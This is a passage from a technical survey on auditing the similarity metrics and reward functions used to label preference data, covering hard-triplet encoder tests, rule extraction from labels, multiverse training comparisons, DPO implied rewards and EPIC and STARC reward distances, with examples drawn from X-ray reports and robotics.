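$$a \cdot p - a \cdot n = \underbrace{a_S \cdot (p_S - n_S)}_{\text{preference part}} + \underbrace{a_T \cdot (p_T - n_T)}_{\text{nuisance part}}$$

In the example the margin is 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05. A preference part of +0.10 and a nuisance part of −0.15 would produce this total. (These two numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can observe the split directly.)

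In ordinary data, people who share an opinion tend to express it in similar words. Participants' approval rate was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the fifth of statements most similar to their own than for the least similar fifth. That gap could mean the encoder captures their opinions, or only their vocabulary.

The hard triplets distinguish between these explanations. The table shows how often each encoder put the right statement closer, on natural triplets from 11 deliberation datasets and on the hard triplets. Guessing would give 50%.

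| Encoder | Natural | Hard | Natural, after retraining | Hard, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| E5-large | 60.4% | 26.7% | 63.0% | 78.7% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% | 58.6% | 27.4% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% | 61.1% | 32.8% |

The four encoders look like mediocre but usable measures of agreement on natural triplets, but on hard triplets the best is no better than guessing and two are wrong more than nine times out of ten. A developer who replaced BGE-large with all-mpnet-base and counted reversals would not have noticed this failure, because both encoders make the same mistake.

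### Repairing the distance

The retrained encoders in the table learned from hard triplets on other topics, which language models wrote. To see why this should help, let the nuisance part count with a weight $\lambda$, where ordinary cosine similarity has $\lambda = 1$. The Bradley–Terry loss on a triplet is then

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(\Delta_S + \lambda \Delta_T)}\right)$$

with $\Delta_S$ for the preference part of the margin and $\Delta_T$ for the nuisance part. Blair and colleagues assume that $\Delta_T$ favours the wrong statement on average, even among triplets with the same stance parts. They prove that any $\lambda$ from 0 up to but not including 1 then gives a lower expected loss than 1. The expected loss is convex in $\lambda$ and already rising at $\lambda = 0$, so it keeps rising all the way to 1.

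The same argument implies that the lowest loss lies below zero, where the encoder would treat different wording as a sign of agreement. Blair and colleagues therefore stopped training early. They trained Sentence-T5-XL on 750 triplets for 46 steps, which took less than 20 minutes on one GPU.

An encoder could also do well on hard triplets by learning to always reject the statement with more shared words. The gains on natural triplets, where this would not work, are better evidence of improvement, but they are only 0.8 to 3.4 points. With Sentence-T5-XL, predictions improved for 52% of participants and got worse for 31%. A developer who builds such a test should include some triplets in which the right answer shares more words.

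Another remedy worked better where participants' votes on a topic were available. Blair and colleagues left Sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used the votes to learn a linear map from its embeddings to 20 numbers. Distances between these numbers ordered 77.6% of natural triplets correctly, and 81.1% of hard ones without training on hard triplets. About 50 labelled triplets per topic were enough to match the retrained encoder on natural data. The embedding evidently already contained the opinions, but they had little effect on the cosine. RAPL relied on the same possibility for robots, that an image encoder might already represent what people cared about, and retrained only its last layer on people's rankings.

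Blair and colleagues did not use any of these distances to label training data for a text generator, so their results are a reason for caution about encoders but don't show how many labels in a preference dataset are wrong. That number depends on how often two candidates for the same input differ by a "no" or a reversed claim. Hard triplets also test only the differences that their writers thought of. For example, a set about reversed findings in X-ray reports would not reveal a bias towards masculine forms in translation.

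The test takes little work because a language model can write the variants, but someone still has to check that each one keeps or changes the meaning as intended. When Blair and colleagues deliberately swapped the right and wrong statements in 10% of their training triplets, accuracy on hard triplets fell from 80.0% to 77.1%. With 30% swapped, it fell to 64.1%.

### Asking people what is alike

Test cases written in advance cover known risks. To find out what else a metric overlooks, a developer can ask people to judge similarity. DreamSim did this with pictures, and a robotics method does something similar with movements.

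Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show a person three paths of a robot arm and ask which two are most alike. The name stands for Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning. The method uses the answers to train an encoder, in which $d_{12}$ is the squared distance between the embeddings of paths 1 and 2. If the person picks these two, the loss is

$$\max(d_{12} - d_{13} + \alpha,\, 0) + \max(d_{12} - d_{23} + \alpha,\, 0)$$

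It reaches zero once path 3's distance from each of the other two paths exceeds the distance between those two by at least the margin $\alpha$.

The question deliberately leaves out which path is better. One user may want the robot to keep a mug away from the laptop, and another may want the mug nearby to save table space, but they can still agree that two paths past the laptop are alike. In principle, one set of answers can therefore serve people with opposite preferences, whereas preference rankings, as in RAPL, reflect one user's wishes.

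In simulations with a realistic robot arm and four relevant features, such as the height above the table and the tilt of the gripper, 100 answers were too few to help. With 1,000 answers, the embeddings predicted both the features and the preferences of simulated users better than the alternatives did, including embeddings trained on 1,000 preference comparisons.

Bobu and colleagues then asked ten people, most of them with a technical background, to answer 100 similarity questions each. Only the distances to the table and to the laptop mattered. The encoder trained on all 1,000 answers predicted these two features about twice as well as an untrained encoder. It also predicted each person's preferences better, even when training left out that person's own similarity answers. But the improvement was much smaller than in the simulations, and an untrained encoder is a weak baseline.

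Some participants found it hard to weigh the two features against each other. If one path matches in height and another in distance from the laptop, people can't say which is more similar until they decide which feature matters more. Goodman's question of in what respect two things are similar applies to people as much as to programs. Bobu and colleagues also told participants in advance which two features to consider, so the study does not show what people would have noticed by themselves.

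An audit can use this kind of question without training an encoder. The developer shows someone the reference and two candidates, asks which candidate is more like the reference, and compares the answer with the label. Asking separately which candidate is better helps locate the fault. If people's answers about likeness don't match the labels, the features or weights are probably wrong. If the answers match but people prefer the other candidate, the problem is the reference, or the assumption that closer is better. A stock refusal used as a reference for a chat assistant would produce the second pattern.

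With 400 questions, the measured agreement has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Busy traffic scenes took 42 seconds per pair, and at that rate 400 questions would take one person almost five hours. The total is higher if several people answer each question, but the extra answers are worth collecting because they show where people disagree. DreamSim removed such cases, but an audit should keep them, because a single label would hide a real difference of opinion.

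### Putting the labels into words

Reading pairs one by one makes it hard to see a pattern that runs weakly through thousands of them. Two methods summarise such patterns in sentences. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reduce a dataset to a short list of rules. In constitutional AI, a language model labels data by following written principles. Their method works backwards from the labels:

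1. A language model gets one pair at a time, with its label, and suggests rules that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups similar rules by their embeddings.
3. It keeps one random rule from each group.
4. A language model applies each rule to the pairs, choosing one output or marking the rule as irrelevant.
5. The program ranks the rules by the number of labels they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the best few.

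To test the result, Findeis and colleagues gave the rules to a language model and measured how often it reproduced the original labels.

| Labels | Agreement without rules | Agreement with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| False, useless and rude answers preferred | 0% | 84.4% |
| Human labels from AlpacaEval | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| The same human labels, reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |

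The first two rows come from sets of 30 artificial pairs, which were used both to derive the rules and to test them. The other two come from 65 pairs that the method had not used. For the ordinary human labels, the rules slightly lowered agreement, because the language model's choices already reflected most of the annotators' tastes and a few rules can only simplify them. The rules are still useful as a description of those labels. One run on the AlpacaEval data cost about $2.20 in language model fees.

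On larger datasets, Findeis and colleagues found that a rule preferring numbered lists applied to only 12% of AlpacaEval pairs but matched 73% of the labels on those pairs. A rule preferring overly long answers applied to 97% of Chatbot Arena pairs and matched 57% of their labels. These figures don't prove that annotators wanted long answers, since other rules may explain the same labels as well. Findeis and colleagues also warn that finding no harmful rule is not evidence that a dataset has no harmful bias.

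By default the program discards any rule that applies to less than 10% of pairs, so it can easily miss rare but serious problems. If a metric always scores reports that omit a fracture higher, but only 3% of pairs differ in this way, the rule will not reach the final list. A developer can lower the threshold or test separate groups of patients.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, begin with the differences between outputs and turn to the labels later. They compute an embedding for each output and subtract one from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then expresses this difference through 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. Another checks the description on 300 further pairs, and the program drops descriptions that do not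 fit. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature affects the label:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is the strength of the feature in output A relative to B, and $\ell$ is the difference in length. Including length keeps a feature from getting credit merely because it makes answers longer.

The regression on all 32 features had an average AUC of 0.672 across the datasets, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A reward model trained on the same labels, which does not explain its predictions, reached 0.766. The regression therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. This share ranged from 93% on data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to 30% on an older set of conversations with an assistant.

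The largest effect on LMArena was a dislike of refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The refused requests were often harmful. In another dataset, answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that annotators probably didn't object to sustainability itself, since it came up in answers to people who wanted a formal outfit or help with a website. An auditor who has a description of a preference in words therefore still needs to read the pairs behind it.

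The two methods tend to find different features. Movva and colleagues took the ten strongest features from each method on each of five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 from the method of Findeis and colleagues. Their own features were more specific, while those from the other method tended to be broad, such as answering directly. When they put both sets into one regression, 21 of the broader features still added information, which is some reason to run both methods.

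The first half of Movva and colleagues' method needs no labels, so a developer can run it before choosing a metric to see how the candidates differ. In one dataset, answers from 21 language models differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In another, where a single model was told to give answers with diverse values, the answers differed more in content. If none of the candidate X-ray reports mentions a possible infection, no metric can produce labels that favor or penalize such remarks.

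### What changes when a metric made the labels

Neither group applied its method to labels from a similarity metric, and no one else seems to have done so in published work. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures how strongly datasets favour traits such as politeness and brevity, also compares human labels. It found, for example, that two datasets favoured polite answers while votes from a chatbot arena hardly did.

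Metric-built labels would behave differently because they depend on the reference, which neither method takes into account. Suppose a metric correctly prefers reports that mention fluid when the radiologist found fluid, and reports that don't when there was none. If each case makes up half of the data, mentioning fluid wins half the time and the regression finds no effect. Low overall accuracy would therefore not mean that the labels are random. But if the metric prefers reports without cautious remarks in 65% of pairs, that preference will show up. The methods would tend to pick out preferences that hold whatever the reference contains, which are often the ones nobody intended.

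Movva and colleagues' method is also a poor check on facts. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. If the metric itself compares embeddings, the audit may miss the same factual errors. Both methods work on text, so a developer would have to adapt them for traffic simulations or robot videos.

Metric-built labels are much easier to test than human labels because a metric can score altered outputs immediately. Researchers cannot easily ask the original annotators to judge thousands of altered answers, so descriptions of human labels usually show only correlations. If the descriptions suggest that a metric penalises caution, the developer can add "infection is not excluded" to one report in each of 1,000 pairs, change nothing else, and count how many labels flip. Splitting the count by whether the radiologist also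 mentioned infection would show whether the metric penalises all such remarks or only unsupported ones.

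## Auditing what the trained model learned

If adding "infection is not excluded" to a report flips most of its labels, the metric penalises the remark. The trained model may still make it, because its behaviour also depends on the starting model, the training settings and everything else in the pairs. To find out, a developer has to train a model, and usually several so that they can be compared.

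### Training the same model on different labels

Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, proposed repeating an analysis under every reasonable set of choices, which they called a multiverse analysis. Their example was a study reporting that fertility over the menstrual cycle affects religiosity differently in single women and in women with partners. The analysis depended on choices such as which days count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating counts as single. Steegen et al. listed five such choices, which gave 120 consistent combinations for the first of two experiments. The published combination had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 combinations had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

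A developer can vary the parts of a similarity metric, label the same candidates with each combination, and train a separate model on each set of labels. For example, two encoders, three sets of weights, two aggregation methods and two sources of references make 24 combinations.

Some scoring rules produce nearly the same preference data, so they don't need separate training runs. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* compared its scoring rules on 30,000 inputs with eight candidates each. Two rules with slightly different weights picked the same preferred and rejected candidates for 97.8% of the inputs where both produced a pair. Two rules that used different signals did so for only 14.2%. Eight candidates allow 56 ordered pairs, so chance agreement would be about 2%. After this comparison, the researchers kept seven rules for further testing.

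Everything except the metric should stay the same, including the candidates, the number of pairs and the evaluation. A minimum gap of 0.5 might remove a tenth of the pairs under one metric and half under another, so it is better to drop the same share under each. One metric may also work best with a stronger penalty $\beta$ than another, so a developer can include two or three values of $\beta$ among the choices. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022), which brought the method to machine learning, similarly found that claims about the best training algorithm depended heavily on the learning rate.

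Which of two models scores higher can depend on when in training they are compared. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained chat models with two language models as judges, one trained for judging and one used without that training. After 460 steps, the chat model trained with the untrained judge was ahead, rated 542 against 501, but the other had peaked at 803 earlier. Anyone who compared the models only at step 460 would have picked the wrong judge, so an audit should report scores throughout training.

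The results may also change with the starting model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found similar differences when they trained their own reward models under identical conditions. A developer should therefore repeat at least the most important comparison with a second starting model.

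### How many runs, and what to report

Two training runs on identical labels give different scores, because chance affects the order of the data and other details. Suppose such scores have a standard deviation of $s$. The difference between the averages of two metrics, with $n$ runs each, then has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

If the developer estimates $s$ from the same runs and gets one point, a difference is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds 4.3 points with two runs per metric, 2.3 with three, 1.7 with four and 0.9 with ten. The developer cannot estimate $s$ with only one run per metric, as in several of the experiments in the earlier sections.

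A multiverse needs fewer repeats than this suggests. With one run for each of the 24 combinations, each of the two encoders appears in 12 runs, which form 12 pairs that differ only in the encoder. If the encoder has about the same effect in every combination, the 12 differences together are enough to detect an effect of about 0.9 points. A few repeated runs are still needed to measure how much of the remaining spread is due to chance.

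The report should show the results of all combinations and how much of the spread each choice accounts for. Readers should interpret a range of 70 to 80 differently if nearly all of it comes from the choice of references than if it comes from chance. The report should also show the spread in individual outcomes, such as the share of reports that mention infection, because these may vary widely while the average score stays the same.

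A multiverse analysis still depends on which options someone considers reasonable. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes a dispute over one such analysis, which a critic said overstated the uncertainty because most of its combinations were inferior. A developer could make any result look fragile by including an encoder that confuses "no effusion" with "effusion". The checks before training give a reason to leave such an encoder out.

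### The reward implied by a trained model

A model trained with DPO defines a reward that shows more directly than test scores what the model has learned to favour. The reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$, up to a constant for each input, where $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. For a given text, the log ratio is the sum of the differences between the two models' log-probabilities for each token, as *RMGAP* (2026) sets out. Suppose the starting model gives the words "infection is not excluded" a log-probability of −7 at the end of a report, and the trained model gives them −9. The trained model is then about a seventh as likely to add the remark, and the implied reward for adding it is $-2\beta$.

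For two models A and B trained from the same starting model with the same $\beta$, the starting model cancels:

$$r_A - r_B = \beta \log \frac{\pi_A(y \mid x)}{\pi_B(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

An auditor can look for the words whose probability differs most between a model trained on GREEN labels (A) and one trained on BERTScore labels (B). However, the largest ratios often belong to words that neither model is likely to write. A word with a probability of one in a million under A and one in a billion under B has a log-ratio of 6.9, while a word that A writes 40% of the time and B 20% has a log-ratio of only 0.7. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the common word a score of 0.21 and the rare one a score of almost zero. To test the method, they trained a model to favour ten words related to authority, and the weighted score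 recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried.

Implied rewards are less reliable on unfamiliar text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) attributes this to reliance on superficial cues in the tokens. On one of *RMGAP*'s tests, the implied reward of a DPO-trained Llama model averaged 55.4, compared with 70.0 for a strong dedicated reward model, though the two models were trained on different data. A useful check is whether the penalty for mentioning infection also applies to a paraphrase such as "cannot rule out pneumonia". If not, the model has learned to avoid a phrase and may still express the same caution in other words.

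### EPIC, step by step

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) proposes the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, a single number, computed in three steps, that measures how far apart two reward functions are.

1. Remove differences that cannot affect the best behaviour. If a robot gains five points whenever it enters a room and loses five whenever it leaves, its best route stays the same. Such additions are called potential shaping. For a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, with future rewards discounted by $\gamma$, EPIC cancels them by computing
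$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$
where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions.
2. Compute the correlation $r$ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of test cases. This also removes differences of scale.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, $D = \sqrt{(1-r)/2}$. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71 and exactly opposite ones 1.

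The first step is much simpler for a model that writes a whole answer at once. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that shaping then only adds a constant to the reward for each prompt. As in the derivation of DPO, this constant doesn't affect preferences, and subtracting each prompt's average reward removes it.

Here is an example with two X-rays and three candidate reports for each.

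| X-ray | Report | Reward A | Reward B | A minus average | B minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | b | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | c | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | d | 11 | 12 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | e | 12 | 11 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | f | 13 | 13 | 1 | 1 |

The raw rewards have a correlation of 0.987, which would give a distance of 0.08. The correlation is this high almost entirely because both rewards are ten points higher for the second X-ray, which doesn't affect which report a model prefers. In the last two columns, the products add up to 2 and the squares in each column to 4, so $r = 2/4 = 0.5$ and $D = \sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$.

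The two rewards rank a and b in opposite orders, and also d and e, so they disagree on two of the six pairs. This matches the previous section's formula for reversed labels, which gives the share of reversed pairs as $(2/\pi)\arcsin D$ when scores are roughly normal. That share is 6% at a distance $D$ of 0.1 and 33% at 0.5. Computing EPIC on whole answers is therefore a form of the reversal check, applied to what the models learned instead of to their labels.

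EPIC can reveal differences between rewards that watching a robot would miss. In one of Gleave and colleagues' examples, two rewards lead a robot along the same route across a grid as long as every move succeeds. If the robot may slip, the best route under one of the rewards detours around a dangerous square. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27. In a maze task, a reward learned from preferences had a distance of 0.07 from the true reward and produced an agent almost as good as one trained on the true reward. Another learned reward, at a distance of 0.57, produced an agent that performed very poorly.

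### What STARC improves

If an action leads to two rooms equally often, a reward of 10 for the first room and 0 for the second is worth the same on average as a reward of 5 for either. EPIC counts these two rewards as different. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) removes this difference too, so that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all ways of behaving in the same order. It also proves that a small STARC distance rules out a large loss when an agent follows one reward and the other is the true one, while a large distance means that such a loss is possible. EPIC gives neither guarantee in this form.

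Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between the distance and the actual loss was 0.856 for STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. But these metrics also depend on design choices. When they kept EPIC's first step and changed how it scales and subtracts the rewards, the correlation fell to 0.052. Estimates from samples can also be far off. In a robot-arm task, two equivalent rewards had an estimated distance of about 0.9 instead of 0, although the ranking of the rewards by distance was still right.

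For whole answers, STARC offers little beyond EPIC, though its improvement matters for robots and traffic. No random event follows an answer, so STARC has nothing to remove that EPIC doesn't already remove. With the usual squared norm, the STARC distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of rewards scaled to length one. This equals $\sqrt{2-2r}$, which is exactly twice the EPIC distance.

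Researchers have used EPIC mainly in such settings. For example, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied it to rewards built from CLIP embeddings. Nobody seems to have published EPIC or STARC distances between language models trained on labels from different similarity metrics, although they are easy to calculate for whole answers.

### Test cases that are too narrow

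Both distances depend on the test cases. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except at one spot in the maze, where it is higher than the reward at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on the paths of an expert who walks straight to the goal, and 0.017 on random paths, which rarely reached the spot either. On a mixture of the two kinds of path the distance was 0.397, and an agent trained on Mirage did very badly. BLEURT similarly overrated the German sentence about a helpful hotel, which no ordinary set of translations would have contained. The test cases should therefore include outputs from every trained model in the comparison. Test cases that are too broad also cause errors. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first step can combine states in ways that were absent from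 a learned reward's training data, where its values are inaccurate.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general limit on checks made before training. When a developer edits a reward to remove one bias, as Hein and colleagues did when they added a length control to GREEN, no score on a fixed set of test cases, reward distances included, can always show whether training on the edited reward will help, do harm or shift the problem to another feature. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward. To prove it, they construct four starting models that lead to different outcomes although every score on the test set is the same. For example, favouring short answers does no harm if a model's short answers are as careful as its long ones, but it makes a model overconfident if that model shortens its answers by leaving out statements of uncertainty. Checks before training can still be useful,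 because the theorem shows only that they can fail.

Lamparth and colleagues also produced such a failure. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a standard reward model, with and without a length penalty, using four runs per setting. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the strongest penalty.

| | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
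| Confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty worked as measured by length. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases of this kind and found none that reported enough to rule out such a shift. They recommend generating answers with the trained model and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), regardless of which one the developer meant to change.

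### Evaluating what the labels left out

An evaluation that shares features with the labelling metric mostly shows that training worked, as with the realism score in the traffic experiments. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) provides another example with REDS, a method that learns a reward for robots from demonstrations divided into subtasks. On a furniture assembly task, the reference used for evaluation was also a division into subtasks. REDS had an EPIC distance of 0.07 from it, while three other methods were between 0.60 and 0.70, hardly better than an unrelated reward. On four simpler tasks, where the reference was a hand-written reward, REDS had a much smaller lead, at 0.47 to 0.54 against 0.56 to 0.71 for the others. The assembly task was also more complex, so the shared subtasks may not explain the whole difference.

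A developer can look for such overlap by comparing the features, encoders, training ratings and references used for the labels with those used for the evaluation. Where some overlap is unavoidable, a correction like the one for metric interference in translation removes part of it. It is better to have at least one measure that shares nothing with the labels, such as whether a robot finished the task or what people think of the output.

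LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* shows how much work such an audit takes for chat models. Its researchers used DPO to train separate copies of the same Llama model, one for each of several reward models, then had Chatbot Arena users compare the trained models without knowing which was which. They collected 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models. The margin of error for any one pair was therefore seven percentage points, so the votes could only separate models that differed clearly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the paper on the same project, calls full training runs the gold standard but too expensive for routine use, and looks for cheaper tests that predict their results.

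Overall vote shares can hide a loss in one group of cases, just as the overall scores for X-ray reports hid the collapse in pneumonia. Developers should therefore break results down by disease, language, type of request or whatever else matters to the people affected. The groups need to be large enough, because a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about 10 points with 100 cases and about 20 points with 25. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 14 findings separately at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one significant result is about 51%, assuming the tests are independent. Developers can avoid much of this problem by naming the most important groups in advance, and they can check a surprising loss in any other group on new cases.

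An audit sometimes needs more than one measure for each concern. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested how reward models score sentences with and without social stereotypes. One model, OffsetBias-8B, strongly preferred sentences that went against a stereotype. But in 69% of pairs, it ranked an irrelevant sentence above a coherent one that contained a stereotype, which an evaluation that only counted stereotypes would have missed.

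### What to publish

Anyone who uses a preference dataset needs to know how the program made the labels. The table gives an invented example for X-ray reports.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Encoder | Name, version 2.1, ninth layer |
| Features and weights | Findings 3, location 1, wording 1, multiplied after squaring |
| Units | Each feature divided by its standard deviation among candidates for the same X-ray |
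| Aggregation | Average over sentences |
| References | One report per X-ray, by 14 radiologists in one emergency department |
| Pairs | Best and worst of four candidates from the starting model |
| Threshold | Gap of at least 0.05, which removed 18% of X-rays |
| Known invariances | Order of findings; often misses a change from left to right |
| Reversed pairs | 21% with GREEN, 9% with a second radiologist's report as the reference |

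Small details belong in the record because they can change labels. In the traffic example with the half-second collision, a note that the multiplication came after the squaring would have settled which of two candidates wins. The encoder version also belongs in the record, because an update can change distances even when the developer's own program stays the same. Publishing the candidates and their scores would also let others relabel the data with their own metric.

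Existing templates cover only part of this. Datasheets for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, record how the data was collected and labelled and whether the labelling software is available. Model cards, a similar template for trained models, report results by subgroup. Neither has specific questions about weights, invariances or who wrote the references. Lamparth and colleagues' checklist adds the scale of the reward and tests with at least two starting models, but it is meant for people correcting a reward rather than building a dataset. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do much the same job but have largely separate research communities, which may partly explain the gap.

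### Who should approve the metric

The developer can approve the encoder, the units and the software. Weights that trade one harm against another also need approval from people who are responsible for the consequences or affected by them. For X-ray reports, that means radiologists and someone who represents patients. They should see pairs of outputs whose ranking the proposed weights would reverse, since few people can judge whether a weight of 3 is better than a weight of 2. A new encoder or set of references needs a new approval, even if the weights stay the same.

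An audit can show which values a metric carries, but not which values are right. More training runs could measure precisely how many extra cases of pneumonia a model finds when trained on one set of labels, and how many extra false alarms it raises, but they would not show how many false alarms an extra case is worth.
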